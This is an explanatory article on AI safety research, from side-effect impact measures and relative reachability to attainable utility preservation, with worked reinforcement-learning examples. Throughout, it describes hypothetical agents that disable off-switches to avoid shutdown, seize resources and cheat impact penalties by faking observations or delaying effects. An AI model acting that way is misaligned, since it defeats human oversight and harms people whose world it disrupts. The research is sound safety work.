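# From Attainable Utility Preservation to Power-Seeking Theorems

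## Side effects and instrumental goals before 2018

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an AI safety technique that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than the one its designers gave it. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed it in 2018 to stop agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. He and his colleagues later formally defined power as how well an agent could pursue a goal, averaged over many goals. They used that definition to prove theorems about when the best course of action for most goals keeps or gains power.

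AUP has roots in two lines of research that developed separately. One concerns side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require and the agent's objective fails to penalise. The other concerns instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still presented them as two technical problems. In its example of a side effect, a machine crossing a room kicks a credit card under a fridge because its designers never thought to penalise kicking credit cards.

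### The mathematics in one example

From 2018 on, researchers stated both problems in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). For AUP, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses an MDP made up of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount rate γ. It also assumes a no-op, ∅, the action of doing nothing.

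A robot might have to carry a box across a room. Its reward function gives 1 when the box reaches the far end and 0 at any other time. The straight path takes two steps, but the robot knocks over a vase on the first. Going around the vase takes three steps. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and a reward on the first step counts in full, the straight path is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

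A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most expected discounted reward possible. That maximum is the optimal value of the state, which Turner calls attainable utility. Here it is 0.9, and the optimal policy breaks the vase. The Q-value is a finer quantity: the value of taking a particular action now and acting optimally for the same reward function afterwards. In symbols,

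$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s')\right], \qquad V_R(s) = \max_a Q_R(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $V_R$ the optimal value, $s'$ the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over whatever chance is involved. If the robot does nothing for one step, it earns 0 and stands where it stood before, so the Q-value of ∅ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting a step costs exactly as much as the detour.

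Nothing ties a Q-value to the reward function that the robot in fact has. Consider another one for the same room, which pays 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole. A vase that stays whole for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under this reward function the straight path has a Q-value of 0, while the detour and the no-op each have 10. (If the vase survived the collision half the time, the straight path would score 5.)

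Now suppose a person will switch the robot off at the end of its first step unless it spends that step disabling the off-switch. Under the box reward, disabling the switch is worth 0.81, because the robot can then cross the room and deliver the box on its third step, and every other action is worth 0. Under the vase reward, the switch makes no difference, because the vase remains standing even if the robot is switched off.

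| Situation | First action | Q-value, box reward | Q-value, vase reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch-off due | Go straight | 0.90 | 0 |
| No switch-off due | Go round | 0.81 | 10 |
| No switch-off due | Do nothing | 0.81 | 10 |
| Switch-off due | Disable the switch | 0.81 | 10 |
| Switch-off due | Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

### What an agent damages

The example of the robot with the box comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems by a team from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper argues that a designer who rewards one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. The box reward in the table is 0.09 higher for the straight path than for the detour, whatever the vase is worth. An agent that maximises such a reward will accept any amount of damage for a tiny gain on the task.

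The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list in advance every possible disruption to a room that also contains electrical sockets and plaster walls. They saw two reasons to look for a general remedy. The first was that side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example. The second was that side effects are probably bad on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want.

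The obvious general remedy is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for how much it changes its environment. Amodei and colleagues considered some simple versions and found problems with each. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state has reason to resist natural changes and changes made by other people. The penalty can instead be based on a comparison with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but suddenly stopping while carrying something heavy is not really passive. The measured impact also depends on how the environment is described, since a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as a constantly changing one.

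Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been suggesting penalties of this kind since the early 2010s, to little response. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, recalled that his own survey of the early literature had turned up four papers, Armstrong's original article among them. The most developed proposal came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They had much more powerful systems in mind than a cleaning robot. Shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam, and a sufficiently capable system with that goal might find it. Rather than enumerate the harms, they proposed that the system maximise

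$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ the penalty for impact (in their notation $R$ is not a reward), and $\mu$ the weight of the penalty. They put a ceiling on $u$ and none on $R$, so that no success at the task could pay for unlimited impact.

The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever manages to turn the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagined the start signal passing through a noisy medium with a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through $X$. Taken atom by atom, the worlds with and without $X$ always differ, so they described each world $w$ by a long list of coarse variables, $V_w$: the air pressure in Dhaka, say, or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. One version of the penalty is the largest shift in probability that the AI causes in any combination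 of them:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the items on the list. Because the penalty uses probabilities estimated beforehand, it also leaves out effects that nobody could have predicted. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then happens to decide a close election, the effect is large but should not count.

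Another version comes closer to AUP. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested gathering a large set of different utility functions and checking that knowledge of $X$ makes little expected difference to any of them. Like AUP, this measures impact using many goals, but it tracks how well the world is expected to turn out by the standard of each goal, while AUP tracks how well the agent could do if it pursued each goal. For example, if a robot pockets the only key to a storeroom and never uses it, the storeroom's contents hardly change, but the robot's ability to use them changes a good deal.

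Armstrong and Levinstein suggested starting with a huge $\mu$, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that the first reduction that makes the AI act could also make it dangerous, with no safe range in between. There may be no safe setting, because people will report and discuss what an AI did, and that is an impact. The penalty also rules out large effects that people want, so the AI would refuse to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. To get around this, they proposed having two AIs each compute one coordinate for the laser, both acting as though the other were switched off. This fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

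Amodei and colleagues also suggested penalising an agent's influence. For example, one might prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. They proposed measuring influence with empowerment, a quantity from information theory. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A robot that can reach four distinguishable places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot that ends up in the same place whatever it does has none. Salge and colleagues intended empowerment as a proxy for preparedness. People prefer having a corkscrew to not having one, even with no bottle in the house, and would rather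 be rich and free than poor and in prison. Agents in that literature maximise empowerment, which leads them to avoid death because death is equivalent to zero empowerment.

Amodei and colleagues proposed minimising empowerment, and then explained why this would not work as it stood. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, which can differ from how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximum empowerment, though hardly anything in the world has changed. Penalising empowerment can also give an agent a reason to smash a vase, since it then has one fewer thing it could affect later. Turner and colleagues added that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes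 the actions. These objections apply to measuring influence in bits, and do not refute the underlying idea that what an agent could do matters as well as what it does.

### What an agent acquires

The literature on instrumental goals started with a different kind of agent, one whose objective does not obviously omit anything the agent could break. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) began with a chess-playing robot and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The argument did not assume malice or a wish to live. Omohundro (2009) summarized the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by the robot's own standard.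 Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to collect them. It also has a reason to protect its goal from alteration, because a future version with some other goal would not play chess. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower may resist. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them serves most people's ends. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the idea of AI drives as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue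 them. He added that the argument for self-preservation requires a goal that reaches some way into the future, and that an agent may have reason to change its own goals, for instance so that others will trust its promises.

The off-switch in the table is a small example of the thesis. The box reward gives the robot a reason to disable the switch, as would a reward for washing windows all week, but the vase reward does not. Whether survival is "convergent" in this room depends on how many of the possible reward functions resemble the box reward and how many resemble the vase reward, and on how one counts them. The thesis is vague on this point because neither Omohundro nor Bostrom offered a way to count.

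Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the first substantial mathematics on the subject in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent holds resources, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources and yield new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for each region's final state, and the agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total.

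An agent may still take resources from a region it is indifferent to, meaning that the region's term in the sum is constant, even if people live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a cheap lunch as a course of action within a region that may need resources to start but never uses them up, and that yields something new along the way. Their main theorem is that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if a plan elsewhere that uses what the cheap lunch yields scores higher than the best the agent can do elsewhere without taking anything from the region. The proof is short, because a strategy that takes nothing from the region can do no better than the lower score elsewhere, and the region itself contributes the same constant either way.

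An agent may take the region's resources even if it cares a little about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ by 5 points of utility, and using its resources elsewhere would add 6 points, every optimal strategy involves taking them.

They illustrated this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells holding 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a cell. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. Suppose the agent gives no weight to a region of 100 cells, and the other regions contain at least 100 zeros between them. Every optimal strategy then burns at least 99 of the 100 cells, because the energy from each can turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. Even if the agent does give the region weight, it burns the cells or sets them to 1, leaving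 at most one 0.

Several optimists had suggested that powerful machines would trade with people, or would leave the Earth alone because space holds enough resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an agent in the model trades only while trade yields more than taking, and that plentiful resources elsewhere give it no reason to skip a region that also yields a net gain. The theorem shows only that such an agent would strip the biosphere if doing so yielded a net gain. Whether there would be a net gain is an empirical question, which they answered with rough figures for sunlight and biomass.

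*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* describes its mathematics as not difficult and acknowledges that its results have limited reach. The agent is a perfect maximiser, and the theorems do not show when a limited system would start to behave this way. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model handles self-preservation only crudely, by stipulating that the agent loses all its effective actions if some region enters a certain state. Two further gaps matter for later work. First, the theorem that the agent must take resources applies to one utility function at a time, and only if a suitable "cheap lunch" exists for that function. It therefore does not establish what share of utility functions lead an agent to take resources. Second, the model treats resources as a set. Adding to the set never hurts, but the model does not rank different holdings such as one agent's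 factory and another's fleet of ships.

Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda, quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had also listed the same two worries as separate obstacles: objectives that fail to match human values, and the tendency of any sufficiently capable system to secure its own existence and resources. Researchers working on the first measured what an agent damages, using shifted probabilities or distance between states. Those working on the second studied what an agent acquires, but could only describe it as more or less. Empowerment came closest to serving both purposes, since one literature already sought to maximise it and another to minimise it, but it counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of how useful they are for any goal. Q-values do take goals into account, and in the table they show damage as a fall and acquisition as a rise. Breaking the vase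 lowers what the robot can achieve for the vase reward from 10 to 0, and disabling the switch raises what it can achieve for the box reward from 0 to 0.81.

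## 2018: penalising the loss of reachable states

One way to measure damage without listing every kind is to check whether the agent could undo it. For example, a robot can put back a chair it has moved but can't restore a vase it has broken. Researchers had built this idea into learning algorithms before 2018. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, in which the agent learns one policy for its task and a reset policy for returning to the initial state afterwards. If the reset policy's value drops sharply after an action, the agent has probably done something irreversible.

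A simple reversibility penalty gives the reset policy a reward of 1 for reaching the starting state and penalises the agent by 1 minus that policy's value. The penalty is 0 at the start and 1 once the agent can no longer get back. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind found two faults with such penalties. One was the familiar problem with comparing to the starting state, which gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything, including by eating their own lunch. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, the team used a baseline of inaction, though the choice of baseline was later disputed too.

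The other fault appears when the task requires an irreversible action. A robot must break eggs to make an omelette. Once it has broken the first egg, the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so setting fire to the kitchen would not increase it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a blog post about the paper, called this the "what the hell effect". Replacing the penalty with a strict ban on irreversible actions would not help, because the robot could no longer make the omelette. The fault is likely to be common outside toy examples, since, as Barnett pointed out, every action in a complex environment is irreversible in some sense.

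### Counting the states that go out of reach

The DeepMind team's solution was to consider every state the environment could be in, rather than only the starting state. Let $N_\pi(x;s)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $s$. The discounted reachability of $s$ from $x$, which they first called coverage, is

$$C(x;s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;s)}\right].$$

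The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. As γ approaches 1, the number of steps stops mattering. In a deterministic environment, this undiscounted reachability is 1 for every state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest.

Relative reachability compares the current state $s_t$ with the baseline state $s'_t$, and averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

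$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(C(s'_t;s) - C(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The agent then maximises its task reward minus β times this penalty, where β is a weight the designer chooses. The June 2018 paper used the plain sum. Krakovna and colleagues added the division by the number of states, which changes only the scale of β, in a revised version, *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019).

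Because the formula takes a maximum, the penalty counts only losses, and a state that becomes easier to reach cannot offset a loss elsewhere. Empowerment does allow such offsets. If an agent destroys one set of options and opens up another of the same size, its empowerment stays the same, but relative reachability penalises the loss.

An example with a box in a three-by-three room shows how the penalty works. The box starts on the middle square, and the agent's task is to clear that square. The agent can push the box but not pull it. While the box is in the middle, the agent can eventually get it to any square. One push moves it against the middle of a wall. The agent can then only slide it along that wall, because pushing it back would mean standing inside the wall, so the box can reach only three squares, including the one it is on. A second push, along the wall, puts the box in a corner,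 where the agent can no longer move it.

A state of this room includes the positions of the agent and the box. The agent can always walk to any of the eight squares that the box leaves free, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. The penalties below are calculated without discounting, with the untouched room as the baseline.

| Position of the box | States still reachable | Reversibility penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
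|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 24 | 1 | 48/72 ≈ 0.67 |
| In a corner | 8 | 1 | 64/72 ≈ 0.89 |

The reversibility penalty makes the second push free, and relative reachability charges another 0.22 for it.

Discounting matters for damage that the agent can repair. Suppose the agent can glue a broken vase back together in twenty steps. The undiscounted penalty for breaking it is 0, because every state with a whole vase remains reachable. The discounted penalty is positive, because those states now take more steps to reach than if the agent had walked round the vase. However, the formula measures distance only in steps, so a state that the agent could get back in one step at ruinous expense would still count as close.

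The penalty rises with the amount of damage, but less than proportionally. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the measure with two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. With more vases, each further breakage halves the number of states still reachable, so the third vase adds 0.125 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The team had criticised reversibility penalties for treating one broken vase like a hundred, but under their own measure the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The agent always has some reason to spare the next vase, but after the first few, saving a little time on the task could outweigh it.

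### The gridworld experiments

The 2018 paper tested the penalty in gridworlds, which are small environments made of squares, with an agent that learned a table of Q-values by trial and error. It compared undiscounted relative reachability with the reversibility penalty described above and with a distance penalty in the spirit of Armstrong and Levinstein, which added up how far the agent and an object were from their baseline positions.

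In the first gridworld, a box stood between the agent and its goal. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. On the shortest route, it pushed the box down into a corner. On a route two moves longer, it pushed the box to the right and could still push it back. A performance score hidden from the agent subtracted 10 if the box was in the corner, so the short route scored 35 and the longer one 43. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route, and the agent with the reversibility penalty took the short one. The reversibility penalty was the same for both routes because neither allowed a return to the starting state. Even if the agent pushed the box to the right and then back, it would end up on the far side of the box.

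In two more gridworlds, a conveyor belt carried an object towards an irreversible outcome. In one, the belt carried a vase that would fall off and break, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off the belt. The agent with the distance penalty rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken anyway. In the other, the belt carried a dish of sushi that a person was about to eat, and the agent earned no reward for touching it. The agent with the reversibility penalty took the sushi away. The agent with relative reachability behaved as intended in both.

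These two tests show less than the box test does, because Krakovna designed them to expose bad incentives that a penalty might introduce, and an agent with no penalty would pass them. The sushi result also changed when the team later added a rewarded goal to the gridworld to help the agents learn. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the revised paper, reports that the reversibility penalty then no longer led the agent to interfere, "arguably, for the wrong reason". The agent could not reach the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna described this as an artefact of the gridworld.

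The box result held up better in the revised experiments, where the agent estimated reachability from the moves it had seen. In the 2018 experiments, the team had computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the revised results over 20 runs and rescaled the scores so that the safe route counted as 1 and pushing the box into the corner counted as 0. With each of three baselines, relative reachability scored close to 1 and the reversibility measure scored 0.

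The way they chose β weakens the result somewhat. For each penalty, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance score, which already includes the designer's view of where the box should go. The experiment shows that a suitable weight exists for this gridworld, but a designer who did not know in advance what damage to look for would have to find the weight some other way.

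### The cost of comparing every pair of states

To compute the penalty, the agent needs the reachability of every state from every other state. In the revised experiments, it kept a table with one entry for each pair of states. Whenever it moved from a state $x$ to a state $y$, it updated the entry for every pair whose first state could lead to $x$ and whose second state could be reached from $y$. An environment with $n$ states needs $n^2$ entries. The nine-square room has 72 states and needs 5,184 entries, which is manageable, but each added object multiplies the number of states. A room with twenty vases, each whole or broken, has about a million states even if nothing else can change, and so needs about a trillion entries.

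Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was intractable in environments more complex than a gridworld. The agent also does not know all the states when it begins training, and it needs a simulator to calculate the baseline. They suggested estimating reachability for a set of representative states instead.

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tried an approximation of this kind in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They wanted to avoid side effects because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Since nobody knows what the later task will be, they treated every state as an equally likely goal and rewarded the agent for being able to reach each goal as quickly as it could have from the baseline. A reversibility penalty is the special case in which the only possible later task is returning to the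 start.

In a deterministic environment, the approach gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose the agent is $n$ steps from some goal and would have been $n'$ steps from it in the baseline. The 2020 method gives a reward of $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$, and relative reachability gives a penalty of $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The agent cannot affect $n'$, so maximising the reward is equivalent to minimising the penalty.

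They tested the method on variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collecting coins can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it cannot retrieve them. With two boxes and two coins, an agent with a reversibility penalty caused an average of two side effects per episode, while the exact version of the new method caused none. With three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. The approximate version used a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could get from one state to another, trained on ten goal states at a time from a stored set of a hundred. It averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three boxes, where the reversibility penalty averaged 3. So the approximation could handle the larger puzzle, but even with only three boxes it caused about a third as many side effects as the reversibility penalty.

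Choosing representative states also means deciding which states matter. The exact measure involves the same decision because it gives every state equal weight, which can produce odd results. For example, a room might contain a vase, whole or broken, and a pack of cards, either burnt or lying in some order. Breaking the vase puts half of the states out of reach, while burning the pack puts nearly all of them out of reach because the cards have enormously many possible orders. The undiscounted penalty for burning the cards is therefore almost twice the penalty for breaking the vase, even if the vase is priceless.

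The 2018 team also defined a version for large environments that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, but this requires someone to decide which states are similar. In their revised paper, they proposed giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure with no information about human values probably could not be useful. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People mind only if the water was special, which the robot cannot tell without knowing something about what people want. She was unsure whether learning such weights would be easier than learning human values directly, though she thought a separate penalty might at least make the agent's reward function easier to interpret.

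$C(x;s)$ is the optimal value, from $x$, of a reward function that gives 1 for reaching $s$ and 0 otherwise, so an average over states is an average over goals. Turner and colleagues therefore treated relative reachability as a special case of AUP, in which the agent's other goals are to reach each of the possible states and only losses of value are penalised. These goals are very narrow, because each requires an exact arrangement of everything in the environment. The vase reward from the box-carrying example is broader, since it depends on only one vase. Breaking that vase lowers the reward's optimal value by the same amount whether it is the first vase to break or the tenth.

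## 2018–2019: penalising changes in the ability to pursue other goals

Turner developed AUP after getting stuck on a dilemma. An agent penalised for every effect on the world has a reason to restrain people, whose actions also have effects, but an agent penalised only for its own effects has a reason to get people to cause them on its behalf. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a September 2018 post, he stopped trying to measure effects and defined impact as change in the agent's ability to achieve goals.

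An action can reduce or increase the ability to pursue other goals. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up matter and energy needed for other goals, which Turner called opportunity cost. Devising a much better general-purpose algorithm makes nearly every goal easier, which is instrumental convergence. Turner counted both as impact, so a single penalty would cover both the damage that worried Amodei and colleagues and the resource acquisition that worried Omohundro.

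### The 2018 version

Turner began with every goal that a computer program could express. Each is a utility function $u$ that scores the agent's future actions and observations between 0 and 1, and a shut-down agent always scores 0. In simplified notation, the penalty for an action $a$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(a) = \sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\big|Q_u(a) - Q_u(\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the length of the program for $u$, so simple goals count for more, and $Q_u$ is the most $u$ the agent could expect to achieve afterwards.

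To set a limit on impact, Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip on command. The penalty for using it is the unit of impact, and the designer gives the agent a budget of $N$ units. The agent maximises its task utility minus a scaled penalty, which is the penalty divided by $N$ units. Task utility never exceeds 1, so the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent is on a row of three squares, and the penalty measures changes in its ability to achieve three goals, which are to be on the left, middle or right square. The agent is 95% sure that a person is about to shut it down. If it disables the off-switch, its expected success at each goal rises from 0.05 to 1, so the penalty is 0.95. Dividing by a unit of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9, which exceeds the budget of one, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If it shuts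 itself down, the scaled penalty is only 0.1. Turner concluded that AUP took major steps towards neutralising Omohundro's drives to self-protect, self-improve and acquire resources.

His general arguments were weaker than the example. He offered a proof that an agent cannot change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other, but one other goal among infinitely many may carry almost no weight in the sum. He also listed ways to cheat the penalty. For instance, an agent could build a device that feeds it whatever observations keep its attainable utilities constant, or delay an impact until after the period the penalty covers. He proposed an extra rule against actions that do not advance the task, and hoped it would block these tricks.

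Nobody can sum over all computable goals, so Turner tested AUP in seven gridworlds with a much smaller set, in which each goal picked out one state of the board. This version is close to relative reachability, which he expected to pass every test except the one with an off-switch. Someone had told him that such tests were like demonstrating the intelligence of AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a reasoning agent, by having it play tic-tac-toe. He conjectured that a random set of goals would be enough for advanced agents, for the same reasons that people worry about instrumental convergence, but he had not yet tried random goals.

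### Leaving room for correction

In February 2019, Turner posted the first version of a paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley and Prasad Tadepalli, his supervisor at Oregon State. They replaced the sum over all computable goals with a finite set of auxiliary goals, and the histories of actions and observations with an ordinary MDP. They also made the paperclip device optional and dropped the rule against cheating.

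Turner and colleagues also changed the paper's emphasis as they revised it. The original abstract of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) presented AUP as an impact measure that matched or outperformed relative reachability on benchmark tasks. The main result in the version they took to a workshop in Macao that August was that random auxiliary goals worked, which they called surprising. The paper appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in 2020.

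They also gave a new reason for wanting low impact. The 2018 post had judged AUP against a checklist of properties an impact measure should have, such as not depending on human values. In a comment under Barnett's 2019 post, Turner wrote that the checklist should no longer guide research, and that researchers should look directly at how to get an AI to do what people want.

Turner and colleagues described that process as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers see what goes wrong and correct the function, and the agent optimises the new one. The aim is to minimise regret over the whole game, which is the gap between the reward the agent could have earned under the correct function and what it did earn. Suppose a factory robot has a faulty reward function. The designers lose little if the robot goes to the wrong place, because they can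 correct the function and try again. But if it wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the function won't enable it to make widgets with that machine.

The agent does not know the correct reward function, so it cannot protect that function's value directly. But spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a wrecked machine interferes with every goal that needs any of its products. Turner and colleagues argued that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, even if that goal is not on its list.

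This argument covers only lasting damage. A robot that blocks a corridor for an hour and then moves may leave every goal as attainable as before, although the people in the corridor have lost an hour. The argument also uses the robot's abilities as a stand-in for people's. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said this was largely because the robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, that limits how much worse things can get by people's standards. The limit holds only to the extent that the robot's success at the correct goal is also success for people, which he acknowledged is not always the case.

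### The penalty and the learning algorithm

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For an action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Each penalty term measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue one auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing for a step. AUP takes the absolute value of this change, so it penalises gains as much as losses and therefore also penalises an agent for escaping a shutdown.

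Q-values have no natural size. A designer who multiplied every auxiliary reward by 100 would make the penalty 100 times larger without changing what any of the goals asked for. Turner and colleagues therefore divided by the total value of the auxiliary goals under inaction:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

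Here $R$ is the task reward, and $\lambda$ is a weight that loosely expresses how wrong the designer suspects $R$ is. Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a constant no longer has any effect, but adding a constant to them still does, because it raises SCALE without changing PENALTY. The designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which is another form of the paperclip device.

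The robot with the box shows how the terms interact. In this example, it has two auxiliary goals: the vase reward, and a reward of 1 for every step the robot is switched on. With γ = 0.9, each is worth 10 if nothing goes wrong. The last column below gives the total discounted AUP reward if the robot takes the listed action first and then acts as well as it can, assuming λ is large enough that it goes round the vase after disabling the switch.

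| Situation | First action | PENALTY | SCALE | Ratio | Total AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch-off due | Go straight | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.50λ |
| No switch-off due | Go round | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Switch-off due | Disable the switch | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.73 − 0.82λ |
| Switch-off due | Do nothing | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The robot spares the vase if λ is above 0.18, but it leaves the switch alone only if λ is above about 0.89. The second threshold is so high because the vase goal does not depend on the robot being on, so it adds 10 to SCALE and nothing to PENALTY. Without the vase goal, the ratio for disabling the switch would be 9/1, and a λ above about 0.08 would be enough. The choice of auxiliary goals therefore affects the result even after scaling.

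An agent can learn all of this by trial and error. It keeps one table of Q-values for each auxiliary goal and another for the AUP reward. After each move, in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, it makes the following updates:

1. For each auxiliary goal, it computes a new estimate, $R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a')$, which is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action for that goal.
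2. It moves the old entry $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ towards the new estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate.
3. It reads the entries for $a$ and for $\varnothing$ from the auxiliary tables, and computes PENALTY, SCALE and $R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)$.
4. It updates the AUP table in the same way, using $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as the reward.

Each move updates every table, so the agent can learn an auxiliary goal's value without pursuing it. It still has to try doing nothing in each state, or the comparison in step 3 will be meaningless.

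Turner and colleagues proved that the AUP table converges in any finite MDP, provided the agent explores enough and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace. Their experiments kept α at 1, so each new estimate overwrote the old one. The proof does not cover a constant α of 1, but this choice does no harm where an action always has the same result.

The tables are also smaller than those for relative reachability in large environments. With 30 auxiliary goals and five actions, the agent stores 31 × 5 = 155 entries per state. In a room with twenty vases and about a million states, that is about 163 million entries, compared with about a trillion for relative reachability, which stores one for every pair of states.

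Scaling has an odd consequence when completing the task ends the episode. Once the episode is over, the agent can earn no more reward for any auxiliary goal, so all of the auxiliary Q-values are 0. The penalty for the final move is then

$$\sum_i \big|0 - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big| = \text{SCALE}(s),$$

and the ratio is exactly 1. If the task pays 1, finishing it is worth 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 the agent still gains 0.33. If λ is above 1, it loses by finishing and does better to stand still, whatever the environment and whichever auxiliary goals the designer has drawn.

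This gives the designer a natural place to start. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, Turner and colleagues suggested lowering the weight until the agent did something useful, and in these tasks they knew that nothing would happen until λ fell to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that there may be no safe setting still applies. Turner also told AXRP in 2021 that even if designers could control an agent's impact, competition would push firms to allow a little more each time, and he expected someone to allow too much.

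### Five gridworlds

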